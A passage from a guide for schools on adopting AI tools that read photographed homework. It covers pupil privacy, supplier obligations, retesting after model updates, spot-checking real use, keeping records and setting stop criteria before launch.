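A photograph of homework can also show a pupil's name, a teacher's comment, another pupil's face or a message on the edge of a screenshot, and the phone may store the place and time in the file. Pupils should crop the picture to the part they need, cover names and never photograph other people. Schools should provide accounts with clear terms on data storage and model training, so that pupils don't have to use their own. In England, the Department for Education expects suppliers to assess data protection risks throughout a product's life, and to get a parent's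 permission before using the original work of anyone under 18 for commercial purposes such as training a model. New York State law requires suppliers to sign an agreement on how they handle student information. When teachers test the tool with pupils' work, they should remove names from the pages or copy the work out by hand, keeping its mistakes.

### What to watch after launch

An update to the system can change its test results, so the school should ask the supplier for notice of model changes and repeat the test after each one. It should also run the test on fixed dates, such as the start of each term, in case the supplier changes the model without notice. It should keep the test pictures and answers off public websites, where they might end up in a later model's training data.

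When the results change, the results for each picture are more informative than the total number of errors. A rise from three errors to six in 60 could easily be chance. But if the system read a diagram correctly in all five attempts last term and now gets all five wrong, something has almost certainly changed. Even a system that was right only 80% of the time on that diagram would fail all five attempts in only about one in 3,000 such tests (0.2⁵). The teacher can then remove that diagram from the homework or add a written description.

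Teachers should also check a sample of real use, for example by picking 20 uploads at random each month and comparing the system's answers with the pictures. They can't rely on pupils to report errors, because most of the mistakes in the statistics study went unreported. If a school receives no complaints, the system may be accurate, or pupils may not have noticed its mistakes.

The school should keep a record of the picture, the question, the answer, the date and, if possible, the model version. Under England's standards, products for learners should already log prompts and responses. Keeping photographs creates privacy risks, so the school should set a date for deleting them. If one pupil receives a wrong explanation, a teacher can use the record to find others who received it. Fixing the product won't correct what those pupils have already learned, so somebody has to teach them the topic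 again.

Before launch, the school should decide what would make it stop using the tool. For example, it could suspend automated marking after any serious error that changed a grade, and suspend use in first lessons if the system begins to fail on diagrams it used to read correctly. Agreeing on how many errors are too many is much harder once teachers have built a term's work around a product.
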